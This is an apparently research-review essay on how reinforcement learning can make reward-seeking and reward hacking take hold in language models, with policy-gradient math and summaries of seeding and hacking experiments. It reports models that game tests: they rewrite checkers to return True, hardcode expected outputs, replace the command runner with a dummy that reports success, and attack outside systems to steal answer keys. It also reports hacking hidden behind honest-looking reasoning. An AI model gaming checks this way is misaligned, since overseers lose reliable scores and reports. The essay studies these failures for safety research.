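Suppose every attempt at a task follows one of two strategies. With probability p, the model works out what the grader accepts and produces that. Otherwise it follows a direct strategy and just tries to do the task. If reward-seeking attempts score r_s on average and direct ones score r_d, the expected reward is

J = p·r_s + (1 − p)·r_d

It helps to track the log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the two strategies are equally common and about 4.6 when 99 percent of attempts are reward-seeking. A policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, moves x in whichever direction raises J, in proportion to how steeply J rises. Since p changes with x at the rate p(1 − p), this gives

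dx/dt = α·p(1 − p)·(r_s − r_d)

where α is the learning rate and t counts updates.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the same result for any number of fixed strategies. In their version, the number that sets a strategy's weight rises at a rate equal to that weight times the amount by which the strategy's reward exceeds the average. With two strategies, this reduces to the equation above, apart from a factor of 2 that can be included in the learning rate.

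The reward difference determines which way x moves. The factor p(1 − p) slows the movement when either strategy is rare. It is 0.25 at an even split, about 0.01 when reward-seeking makes up 99 percent of attempts, and about 0.001 at 99.9 percent.

### When the two strategies score equally

If hardening closes every loophole and reward-seeking earns the same reward as the other strategy, the share of reward-seeking stays at whatever level earlier training produced, whether that is 5 percent or 99 percent.

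Late hardening could make reward-seeking more common if the model also has a strategy that scores badly, such as old exploits that no longer work. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two strategies tie for the best score, the more common one keeps extending its lead for as long as any worse strategy remains. Training reinforces both, but each in proportion to its own share. Suppose 60 percent of attempts are reward-seeking and 30 percent are direct, both always succeeding, and the other 10 percent are failed exploits that score nothing. By the time the exploits have shrunk to 1 percent, reward-seeking has grown to about 79 percent and direct work has fallen to about 20 percent.

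Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that luck can have a similar effect. The group simulated RL with three possible actions, two of which tied for the highest reward and began equally common. The exact average update treats those two alike, but real training estimates the average from a limited number of attempts. Whichever of the two came up more in the first few samples tended to pull ahead and stay ahead. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread between runs.

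Geodesic then applied the model to motives, using an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thought that succeeded equally often in training but led to different behavior outside it. Three simulated runs began with different mixtures of the two, and their success rates were identical throughout training. Only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in a new setting. A developer whose only test is scores on hardened tasks could not tell such runs apart.

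The calculation assumes that training changes how often each strategy appears, but not the strategies themselves. Researchers can build a language model that behaves this way. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After RL on the A questions alone, the model was nearly always Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 to 0 percent on B questions, although nothing had penalised it for answering B questions.

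In another of their experiments, each character answered questions dated up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved the model from one cutoff to the next, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who hardens tasks batch by batch might get the same pattern, with good behaviour extending only as far as the latest batch. The characters were planted, though, so the experiment shows that this pattern is possible but gives little evidence of how often it arises without planting.

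Some evidence from much simpler systems is less artificial. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small image-processing networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a different object. They tested which of two objects each network would pursue. A preference for the first object's colour or shape survived the second stage even when the second object had neither. This fits the standstill, because the first object never appeared in the second stage, so training neither rewarded nor penalised pursuing it.

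Brown and Young also found an effect that the two-strategy calculation leaves out. If the two objects shared a feature, retraining strengthened the network's preference for that feature, and the network came to value the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. The old preference was already enough to reach the goal, so a new one would have added little. A habit of satisfying the grader might block a wish to help the user in the same way, because the habit already produces the correct code. However, preferences for coloured shapes are very different from motives in a language model, so the effect may not carry over.

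### When reward-seeking scores slightly worse

Suppose instead that reward-seeking scores worse by a small amount d. Then x falls at the rate α·d·p(1 − p). Because 1/(p(1 − p)) equals e^x + e^(−x) + 2, adding up the time from a starting value x down to zero, where the two strategies are equally common, gives

T = e^x − e^(−x) + 2x

in units of 1/(α·d). The table shows the results for three starting shares. It also covers a different update rule and the chance that a batch of attempts contains both strategies.

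| Starting share of reward-seeking | Time to reach 50%, simple policy gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient | Chance that eight attempts include both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 2.2 | 57% |
| 99% | 108 | 4.6 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1,013 | 6.9 | 0.8% |

With a learning rate of 1 and a disadvantage of one point in a hundred, the simple gradient would need about 1,300 updates to bring reward-seeking down from 90 percent and about 101,000 to bring it down from 99.9 percent. So a developer who hardens the tasks when reward-seeking is common is much better off than one who waits until it is nearly universal, even though the pressure against it is the same.

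Every update adds α times the reward difference, positive or negative, to the running total T, so the order of training doesn't cause the delay. Undoing a stretch of exploitable training takes as much total pressure as the stretch supplied. If loopholes gave reward-seeking an advantage of 0.03 and hardened tasks give it a disadvantage of 0.01, reversing each exploitable update takes three hardened ones. This supports Mallen and Shlegeris's view that total selection is what counts, as long as there are only two strategies and training follows the exact average.

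The third column shows how much the result depends on the update rule. A natural gradient rescales each update to remove the factor p(1 − p), so x changes at a constant rate, as Barzdukas and colleagues note in an appendix. The earlier selection-model example, in which each update multiplied a motive's relative influence by 1.01, assumed this kind of rule. Under it, shifting a motive that starts at 99.9 percent takes only about three times as long as shifting one that starts at 90 percent. Language-model training follows neither rule exactly, so a developer can't use the calculation to determine whether a very dominant motive is nearly permanent or just somewhat slower to shift.

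### Why rare strategies are hard to reinforce

Many RL methods sample several attempts at the same task and compare each one with the group's average. If all eight attempts in a group are reward-seeking, the comparison can't show whether direct work would have scored better. When 99.9 percent of attempts are reward-seeking, more than 99 in 100 groups of eight contain only reward-seeking attempts.

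Having so many uninformative groups doesn't add to the times in the table, because the average update already includes them, but it does make the updates much noisier. When reward-seeking is at 99.9 percent, 1,000 groups of eight contain about eight direct attempts. If direct work succeeds 70 percent of the time, the success rate over eight attempts typically varies by about 16 percentage points through chance alone, which would hide a true difference of one point. A few chance failures could therefore make the direct strategy even rarer.

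The same limit applies to hacks that a model has yet to discover. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 3 on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Across many variants of RL, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The exploits would have earned reward, but the models seldom tried them. An honest strategy that has become equally rare should be about as hard to bring back through reward alone.

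### What gives one strategy the higher score

On real tasks, the reward difference between a reward-seeking model and an honest one is the sum of several small effects, some of which still favour reward-seeking after hardening. In the earlier example, a model willing to use loopholes scored 73 and an honest one scored 70. If engineers close nine in ten of those loopholes, reward-seeking still has an advantage of 0.3 points, and training still pushes towards it, but more slowly. Training pushes the other way only if other effects lower the reward-seeking model's score by more than 0.3 points.

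A model that first learns to do its tasks properly can also switch to hacking eventually, even if the hack has only a small advantage. Geodesic simulated a model that could solve 80 percent of its tasks faithfully and had a hack that always worked. When the hack was rare enough at the start, the model first learned to do the tasks properly, then switched to the hack with more updates.

The most obvious disadvantage of reward-seeking is that the model can guess wrong about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggested that training might correct these guesses and leave the motive alone. If so, the disadvantage fades as the guesses improve, and it puts only a finite amount of total pressure on the motive.

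Suppose that wrong guesses reduce the model's reward by 0.02 at first, that this loss halves every 1,000 updates, and that the learning rate is 1. Over all future training, the pressure adds up to about 29 on the scale of T. Bringing reward-seeking down from 90 percent to 50 percent takes 13, so this pressure would be enough to bring it down further, eventually to about 8 percent. Starting from 99 percent, reaching 50 percent takes 108, so reward-seeking would only fall to 98.6 percent before the model's guesses became too accurate to lose it any reward.

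Length penalties, which deduct reward for long outputs, could also count against reward-seeking, because working out what a grader rewards takes words. The late-training version of o3 in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is an extreme case. Almost any interaction set off very long reasoning about what the environment was really about, including layers of speculation about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. A length penalty would deduct a lot of reward for this. But the model could avoid most of the deduction by reaching the same guess in one line, or without writing anything down, so the penalty might shorten the reasoning and leave the motive in place. A reward-seeker would then lose no more reward than other models, and developers would have lost a useful sign of the motive.

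Training also weakens a motive that sometimes leads to lower-scoring behaviour. Geodesic suggests that this may put schemers at a disadvantage, because a schemer has some chance of defecting when it could have behaved well, and an honest motive doesn't. Even if scheming was much more common at first, the honest motive might slowly replace it. This works only if the defections happen where a grader can penalise them. A strict reward-seeker would also lose reward in honest tests if developers penalised models for accepting the offers.

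### What the calculation leaves out

Some common methods divide each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of scores in the group, which can make a tiny difference matter a lot. If seven reward-seeking attempts all score the same and one direct attempt scores slightly higher, the direct attempt's normalised advantage is about 2.6 whether the gap was 0.1 or 0.001. So on tasks that the model nearly always solves, a slight length penalty could discourage reward-seeking quite strongly. On tasks where success depends on luck, the spread comes mostly from that luck, so normalising changes little.

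Developers may also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its outputs varied. In the two-strategy model, that would pull reward-seeking back towards 50 percent even when the scores are tied. But real bonuses apply to the words the model produces, so if both strategies lead to the same words, the bonus doesn't affect the balance between them.

The two strategies also share model weights and much of the same knowledge about code, so an update that strengthens one may strengthen or weaken the other. Some attempts don't fit neatly into either strategy. A model may fix a function partly to help the user and partly to satisfy the checker, and Geodesic suggests treating such motives as a weighted mixture.

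Finally, the reward difference rarely stays fixed during real training. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that much AI safety theory assumes a single objective and a fixed set of tasks, while current post-training mixes different reward functions with supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on worked examples first reduced reward-seeking from 99.9 percent to 90 percent, training on reward could then remove the rest much faster, so the two methods might work better together than either alone.

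### The "Physics of RL" model

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, drops two of these simplifications by allowing each strategy to improve with practice and allowing training on one task to affect others. The post examines when RL would make reward-seeking common in a model that starts with very little of it. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of tasks and acts on that reasoning, which is a stricter definition than Højmark and colleagues use.

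The expected reward in a single environment has the same form as before:

R = p·S + (1 − p)·L

S is the reward-seeking skill, meaning the average score of attempts that reason about reward. L is the local skill, the average score of attempts that don't. The post calls S − L the skill gap. All three quantities follow S-shaped curves between 0 and 1, so each has its own log-odds. With x, a and b for the log-odds of p, S and L, the dynamics that the post describes are

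dx/dt = α·p(1 − p)·(S − L)

da/dt = β·p·S(1 − S)

db/dt = γ·(1 − p)·L(1 − L)

The first line is the earlier equation with scores that can change. In the other two lines, a skill grows faster the more often the model uses it, and levels off as it approaches a perfect score. The constants α, β and γ are the "learnabilities". Either strategy can eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which one gets there first.

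Reward-seeking can win out over the local skill in one environment in two ways. It may score better from the start, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too soon. Or it may start level or behind but improve quickly enough with practice to overtake the local skill.

With many environments, progress in one also carries over to others. The first equation becomes a sum over every environment j that affects environment i:

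dx_i/dt = Σ_j C_ij·α_j·p_j(1 − p_j)·(S_j − L_j)

C_ij measures how much of a change in environment j carries over to environment i, and each of the two skills has its own transfer terms. If all N environments are alike and a fraction c of each change carries over, the effective learning rate is 1 + (N − 1)c times the original. With 100 environments and a transfer of 0.1, reward-seeking grows about eleven times as fast as it would in one. A trick that only helps parse one kind of file doesn't get this increase, because it is useless in other environments.

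This leads to the post's main prediction, that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. A strategy that starts at a small share p₀ needs a time of roughly 1/p₀, divided by its effective learning rate and the skill gap, to become common, and it has to do so before the local skill closes that gap. If reward-seeking starts at a share ten times smaller, it therefore needs about ten times as many environments to become common. Under a natural gradient, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of 1/p₀, so reward-seeking would need much less diversity to take over. The post also reports a qualitatively similar pattern in simulations where environments differ and transfer weakens as they become less alike.

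In the model, training may keep favouring reward-seeking after late hardening, even on tasks with no loopholes. After a long exploitable phase with reward-seeking at 99 percent, the direct strategy has had only 1 percent of the practice. Once the loopholes are closed, both strategies could eventually score equally well, but direct attempts may still score worse for now. This result depends on the assumption that practice at one skill doesn't improve the other, which the post calls probably unrealistic. Both strategies require writing working code, so most of what is learned through one should carry over to the other. The post suggests it may be more realistic that skill at the direct strategy helps reward-seeking but not the reverse, which would make reward-seeking even easier to reach.

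Some commenters objected to the post's assumptions. One wanted the model to account for how hard skills are to acquire. If one general strategy can replace many local skills, training might favor it because it is easier to learn than all of them, even if it was rare at first. But if reward-seeking still depends on local skill in every environment, it is one more thing to learn and brings little benefit, so training might never produce it. The same commenter noted that transfer between environments can't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic also transfers well.

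The point about arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the diversity prediction. The model compares a general strategy with a collection of local ones, so diversity favours whichever strategy is general. A wish to do what the user asked also applies to every task, so diverse training might favour it over narrow habits as much as it favours reward-seeking. Nothing in the model implies that either motive would prevail over the other once the loopholes are gone.

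Another commenter asked how reward-seeking in the post relates to good and bad outcomes. The author answered that the model only separates actions that happen to earn high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it, not good results from bad ones. A reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there. The commenter objected that this conflates whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats its own grading process as something it can influence, since a system could do either without the other.

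A third disagreement was over the post's claim that deceptive alignment requires reward-seeking. A commenter suggested that a model with a mistaken goal might act deceptively because deception served that goal, without thinking about reward. The author maintained that a model protecting its goals from RL has to reason about the reward process, but conceded that a model trying to avoid being caught in an evaluation might not.

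The post has no experimental results, and it describes analysing existing training runs as hopelessly difficult. It proposes building small language models with a known skill gap, fine-tuning them to make reward-seeking common enough to study, and then checking whether RL follows the predicted curves. Researchers could extend this to late hardening by training one copy until reward-seeking reaches 90 percent and another until it reaches 99 percent, then training both on the same hardened tasks, where reward-seeking has the same small disadvantage. The second copy should take about eight times as long to fall to 50 percent under the simple policy gradient, but only about twice as long under the natural gradient.

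## Whether the motive is seeded before reinforcement learning

The two-strategy calculation and *Physics of RL* both start from a given share of reward-seeking without explaining where it comes from. Hardening every task before the first RL update should prevent reward-seeking if RL creates it, but not if the model already learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning. In several recent experiments, researchers varied what a model saw before RL and then trained it on exploitable tasks. Most of these experiments measured reward hacking, so they are better evidence of where hacks come from than of where the motive comes from.

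### What a model may know or do before RL

A model may know that graders exist and that training rewards high scores. It may also know particular hacks, for example that a test runner can record a program that exits early with code 0 as having passed. And it may have some tendency to hack, meaning that it hacks in some fraction of its attempts.

RL acts directly on a model's tendency to try hacks, because only attempts receive scores. Knowledge of hacks matters mainly because a model can't try one that doesn't occur to it.

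### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task in which a model can pass the test without solving the problem. The model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, so it can fill in the blank honestly, change the target to something it can reach, or rewrite the check so that it always returns True.

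During RL, the model receives a reward if the returned test passes and a small additional reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle and count a hack whenever the test passes but the answer is wrong.

They first trained eight open-weight models with RL alone. The prompt told every model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed, and every model could see and edit the test's code. Even so, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle.

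The researchers then added a fine-tuning stage before RL. They collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter examples this way, but an example can pass by rewriting the check instead of solving the puzzle. About 1.2 percent of the kept examples, roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without encouragement, usually after failing to find a solution.

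After fine-tuning on these examples, the models still hacked at a rate near zero, but most of them then learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to hack from RL alone, ended up hacking 96 percent of the time when it gave its most probable answer and 85 percent when it sampled more freely. Its ability to solve the puzzle honestly declined as it hacked more.

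Two models can look equally honest before RL and respond to it very differently. A model that hacks once in 3,000 attempts will show no hacks in about 72 percent of tests of 1,000 attempts. But with 32 puzzles per step and eight attempts at each, 100 steps of RL produce 25,600 attempts, which would include eight or nine hacks for training to reinforce. The same problem arises when a late countermeasure reduces hacking to a rate too low for a test to detect.

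Seeding didn't work on every model. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout RL despite the same fine-tuning, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test the idea.

To check whether the resistant small models had seen too few hacks, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Three small models learned to hack from every set, most slowly from the one with 5 percent. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent with each set. With the 5 percent set, Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent, while both ended at 45 to 52 percent with the other two sets.

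Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks is what matters. However, their test kept the size of the set fixed, so the proportion and the number of hacks rose together and their effects can't be separated. A comparison with the larger dataset helps a little, because Llama3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 2,000 examples with 100 hacks than on 15,599 examples with about 190. But the larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzle and left it with less to gain from hacking.

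The results for Qwen2.5-3B support the same conclusion. It hacked about 60 percent of the time after RL alone, but plateaued at about 19 percent when it was first fine-tuned on examples that included 5 percent hacks. The other 95 percent were honest solutions, so the fine-tuning taught the model both strategies. For a model that was going to discover a hack anyway, the honest examples may have mattered more than the hacks.

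The examples also seem to have influenced which hack a model used. After fine-tuning and RL, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with RL alone, always changed the problem instead. In one published attempt, it had to reach 57. It tried three sums, decided the puzzle might contain a mistake, and changed the target to 175 because one of its sums came to that. This could be a confused attempt to be useful. On the same puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned that overriding the check would guarantee the test passed, which sounds more like reward-seeking. But the prompt had told it to make the test pass, and it may have learned this reasoning from o4-mini's examples.

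The habit carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, 3 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks for the original Qwen2.5-7B, and 38 percent were hacks after fine-tuning and RL. These hacks were different, since the model hardcoded the expected outputs and left the checking function alone. Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that models learn a general disposition to exploit whatever is scored. But a habit of passing visible tests by any means would produce the same result, and the researchers didn't vary what the model believed about its grader.

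### Filtering before training and penalties during it

The same study compares several ways to stop Qwen2.5-7B from hacking. They either remove every hack from the fine-tuning data before running the same RL, or leave the data unchanged and intervene during RL.

| Measure | When it applies | Hacking | Honest success on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the examples | Before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
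| Penalise detected hacks | From the start of RL | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | From the start of RL | Below 20% | Settles near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to cheat | From the start of RL | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | From the start of RL | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |

Filtering gives the clearest evidence that the examples caused the hacking in this model, because everything else in training stayed the same. It requires a reliable check of each example, but only once, while the penalties need a detector to run on every attempt. Detection is easy in this task because every hack edits something the model should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after reveals it.

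An honest solution earned a reward of 1, a failed test earned 0, and a hack earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With the smallest penalty, a model that never hacked would earn more than one that always hacked only if it solved more than three quarters of the puzzles. With the largest, it would need to solve more than a quarter. This may be why larger penalties reduced hacking faster. Even with the largest penalty, hacking earned more than failing, so the model still had an incentive to hack puzzles it couldn't solve.

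The penalties also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training environment. As the researchers increased the penalty, the hacking rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on a set of harder LeetCode problems. But the HumanEval rate was still about five times that of the original model.

None of these measures was applied late in training. The penalties began with RL, when the model had seen hacks in its examples but had never earned a reward for one. To test a late penalty, the researchers would have had to let Qwen2.5-7B reach its final hacking rate before penalising it. I expect the penalty would reduce hacking even then. If 85 percent of sampled attempts are hacks, about 73 percent of groups of eight contain at least one attempt that isn't, so training would often have an alternative to reinforce, provided the model could still solve some puzzles. But counting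 hacks wouldn't show whether the model had also lost its motive to pass the test.

### Reading about hacks without seeing any

A model can also learn about hacks from text that describes them. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) compared two ways of supplying this knowledge. In one, they described three hacks in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented articles and papers so that it comes to believe what they say. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the hacks, then gave no hints in the prompts during RL.

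The documents taught the models about specific hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But on exploitable coding tasks with no hints, the trained models hacked very rarely before RL, and the original models never did.

Both Olmo models, which come from a fully open training project, then reliably learned to hack during RL using knowledge stored in their weights. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released after its own post-training, did not. They did learn to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even with an instruction not to use them, probably because the description made them try the hacks more often.

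The difference between the Olmo and GPT-OSS models may come from the order of training rather than the models themselves, because the Olmo models read the documents before any post-training and the GPT-OSS models read them afterwards. The researchers also had to encourage more exploration during RL before the models that had read documents would learn to hack. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the exploitable tasks without documents or hints, so the Olmo models might have found the hacks without reading about them.

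The same experiments show why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence about its motive. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Models trained this way learned to hack while their reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. The researchers compared only two pairs of runs and don't claim that the penalty was the cause.

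*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on reasoning about reward as well as hacking. The researchers trained Claude models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a Claude that is driven to maximise reward and often hacks, and the other described a Claude that follows the user's intent and never hacks. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

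In the largest model of one series, the documents about a reward-driven Claude raised hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent and reward-seeking reasoning from 0.5 to 7.3 percent. The documents about an honest Claude reduced hacking to 3.5 percent but raised reward-seeking reasoning to 2.2 percent. Some of these documents said that Claude behaves well because following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. A model that believes this has learned to behave well in order to get reward, but a developer who only counted hacks would see just the improvement.

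Most of these effects shrank with further training. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations, the increase in reward-seeking reasoning was below 1 percentage point. In another experiment, however, the researchers applied RL that encouraged hacking to models whose reward-seeking had fallen very low after supervised training. All the models hacked more, but the ones that had read about a reward-driven Claude showed substantially more reward-seeking than the rest.

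This is the most direct evidence that something close to the motive can be seeded. The documents apparently had a lasting influence that supervised training hid but did not remove. But the researchers used up to 150 million tokens of text about the subject, far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining. They also judged the motive by what the models wrote in their scratchpads.

### Hacking that starts from almost nothing

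Some models learn to hack in RL without deliberate seeding. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems where the model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. The prompt gave no information about this function except its name. Before RL, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of attempts. In every run it learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked 79 percent of the time.

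In another 14 percent of cases, the trained model solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The replacement gained it nothing, which suggests that the habit had become partly automatic. The habit wasn't tied to one function name, because the evaluation drew names at random from a list of ten. Wong and colleagues also trained a copy on the same problems without the loophole, and it hacked about 0 percent of the time, so the hacking came from rewards for the exploit and not from coding practice in general.

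At a rate of 0.09 percent and 256 attempts per step, the original model would produce a hack or an attempted one about once every four steps. RL therefore only had to reinforce something the model already did very occasionally, which is the situation *Physics of RL* describes.

Qwen3-4B may also have learned part of the habit in earlier RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoids this problem by using models from late 2024, before RL on automatically checked tasks became standard. If a newer model hacks, researchers can't easily tell whether the tendency came from their experiment or from the developer's earlier training.

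The same model also behaved very differently in Countdown-Code, where it didn't learn to hack from RL alone and its hacking rate stayed below 20 percent even after fine-tuning on hacks. One likely reason is that honest attempts earned more reward there. In the LeetCode experiment, Qwen3-4B answered without extended reasoning and was seldom correct, so a hack was often the only way to earn the main reward. Golechha and colleagues likewise got more consistent hacking after switching to harder problems, which they filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent.

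In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied, exploitable coding tasks. They gave the models no documents or hints about hacks, but arranged the tasks in a curriculum that encouraged exploration. Both models found hacks fairly easily. Some tasks required a new exploit each time, until GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

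GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack without documents here, although it had failed to learn hacking from documents in the UK institute's experiment. For this model, the choice of RL tasks seems to have mattered more than whether it had read about hacks. But Højmark and colleagues found that it already tended to favour its grader before this training. Anthropic reportedly had much more trouble getting Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts, so the result may not apply to other models.

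Whether RL gave these models a reward-seeking motive is less clear. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced that it would cheat. Both hacked more than before on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game they could win by cheating. But in a maze task where they could have searched the files for the reward function, they usually didn't look. When they did, they exploited it.

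Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. A model with that drive should have improved about equally wherever it could exploit the reward. They also consider other explanations, such as too little training, tasks that were nearly all software engineering, or a slight length penalty that may have discouraged searching. Their conclusion fits the uneven results, but a reward-seeking model that was bad at searching could also produce them.

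Partway through training in one of their tests, the researchers added an emphatic instruction that the model must never hack, while the tasks continued to reward hacking. Reward and hacking dropped for a while and then rose again. The models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts the researchers read. The test shows that an instruction alone can't hold back a habit that training keeps rewarding. Because the loopholes were still open, it doesn't show what closing them late in training would do.

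A larger experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence that RL can create a broader motive. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy its graders, and in simulated security evaluations it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made such attacks, but may still have had a milder form of the motive, since a model can care about its score without being willing to attack other systems to improve it.

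### How much seeding and RL each explain

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) varied the tendency to hack and the reward for hacking separately. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often the judge accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless answer. They also added each kind to the fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent, and rotated the rates between runs so that no kind always had the highest.

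They define the exposure of a hack as

exposure = N × (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

where N is the number of attempts per training step. This is the number of rewarded hacks that a step should produce at the start of RL. In 12 of the main runs the model learned to exploit the judge, and the first hack to take off was the one with the highest exposure in all 12. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only six, and the one the model produced most often in only two. Three runs without seeding produced no exploitation within 300 steps.

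On this evidence, the effects of seeding and RL multiply. RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a hack or the judge never accepts it. The researchers also tested whether a larger dose of a given hack made the model more likely to exploit it. The effect was in the expected direction but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Difficulty also mattered a great deal, as exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A hack that earns the only reward in its group of eight gets a normalised advantage of about 2.5. If five honest attempts also succeed, the same hack gets about 0.5. This supports the explanation for why Qwen3-4B hacked on LeetCode problems but not in Countdown-Code.

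There is no universal exposure threshold. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no hack with an exposure below 1.92 took off, but the hack that Qwen3-4B learned started with an exposure of no more than about 0.23 and became dominant much sooner. The two experiments used different models, tasks and learning rates. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) likewise found in *SimHack* that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine when hacking takes over.

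The influence of seeding can also fade during a run. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two hacks. The hack with higher exposure always became common first, but in three runs the other later replaced it, and in each of these the judge accepted the later hack more often. Seeding had determined which hack RL found first, but the judge's errors then had more influence on which hack prevailed. The later hack could take over only because the model still produced it occasionally.

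For reward hacking, then, seeding mainly affects whether the model finds a hack early enough during RL to matter, and which hack it finds. The rewards and the difficulty of honest work determine whether the hack spreads. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B hacked after seeding, but the same RL produced almost no hacking when the researchers removed the 190 or so seed examples. Seeding mattered much less for Llama3.1-8B, which didn't hack in either case, and for Qwen2.5-3B, which hacked in both.

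These results don't apply directly to the motive. A model that outputs a lone bracket because the judge accepts it need not know that a judge exists. If engineers fix the judge so that it rejects brackets, that hack's exposure drops to zero, however often fine-tuning has taught the model to produce it, but a seeded reward-seeking motive keeps its exposure after the same fix.

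## When grader-following grows during reinforcement learning

A motive that starts from a few seed examples can still change over thousands of RL updates. If reward-seeking reaches its final strength early in a run and then stays fixed, making the tasks harder to hack halfway through comes too late to limit its growth. If it keeps growing, the same change could prevent some of the later growth. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure the motive at several checkpoints of the same run. Counting hacks isn't enough, because a reward-seeking model may be training on tasks that give it no opportunity to hack.

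Højmark and colleagues measured grader-following in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, using a method they call contrastive SDF. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A Python programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time with a for-loop. Both produce the same list, so a model that aims only to solve the task has little reason to prefer either. If a belief about the grader changes which one the model writes, the grader probably matters to it.

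The researchers wrote a description of a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and another in which people who use coding assistants prefer for-loops. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The first copy trained on both sets, about 20 million tokens in total. The second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what users prefer. They left out how AI models behave, because a model might imitate behaviour it had read about.

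Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the prompts didn't mention anyone's preferences. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as the difference between the two copies:

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

G is the grader, D is the rival authority (users, in this example), f is the feature (comprehensions) and ¬f is its opposite (for-loops). The first term is how often comprehensions appear when the model believes the grader wants them and users don't. The second is how often they appear when the model believes users want them and the grader doesn't.

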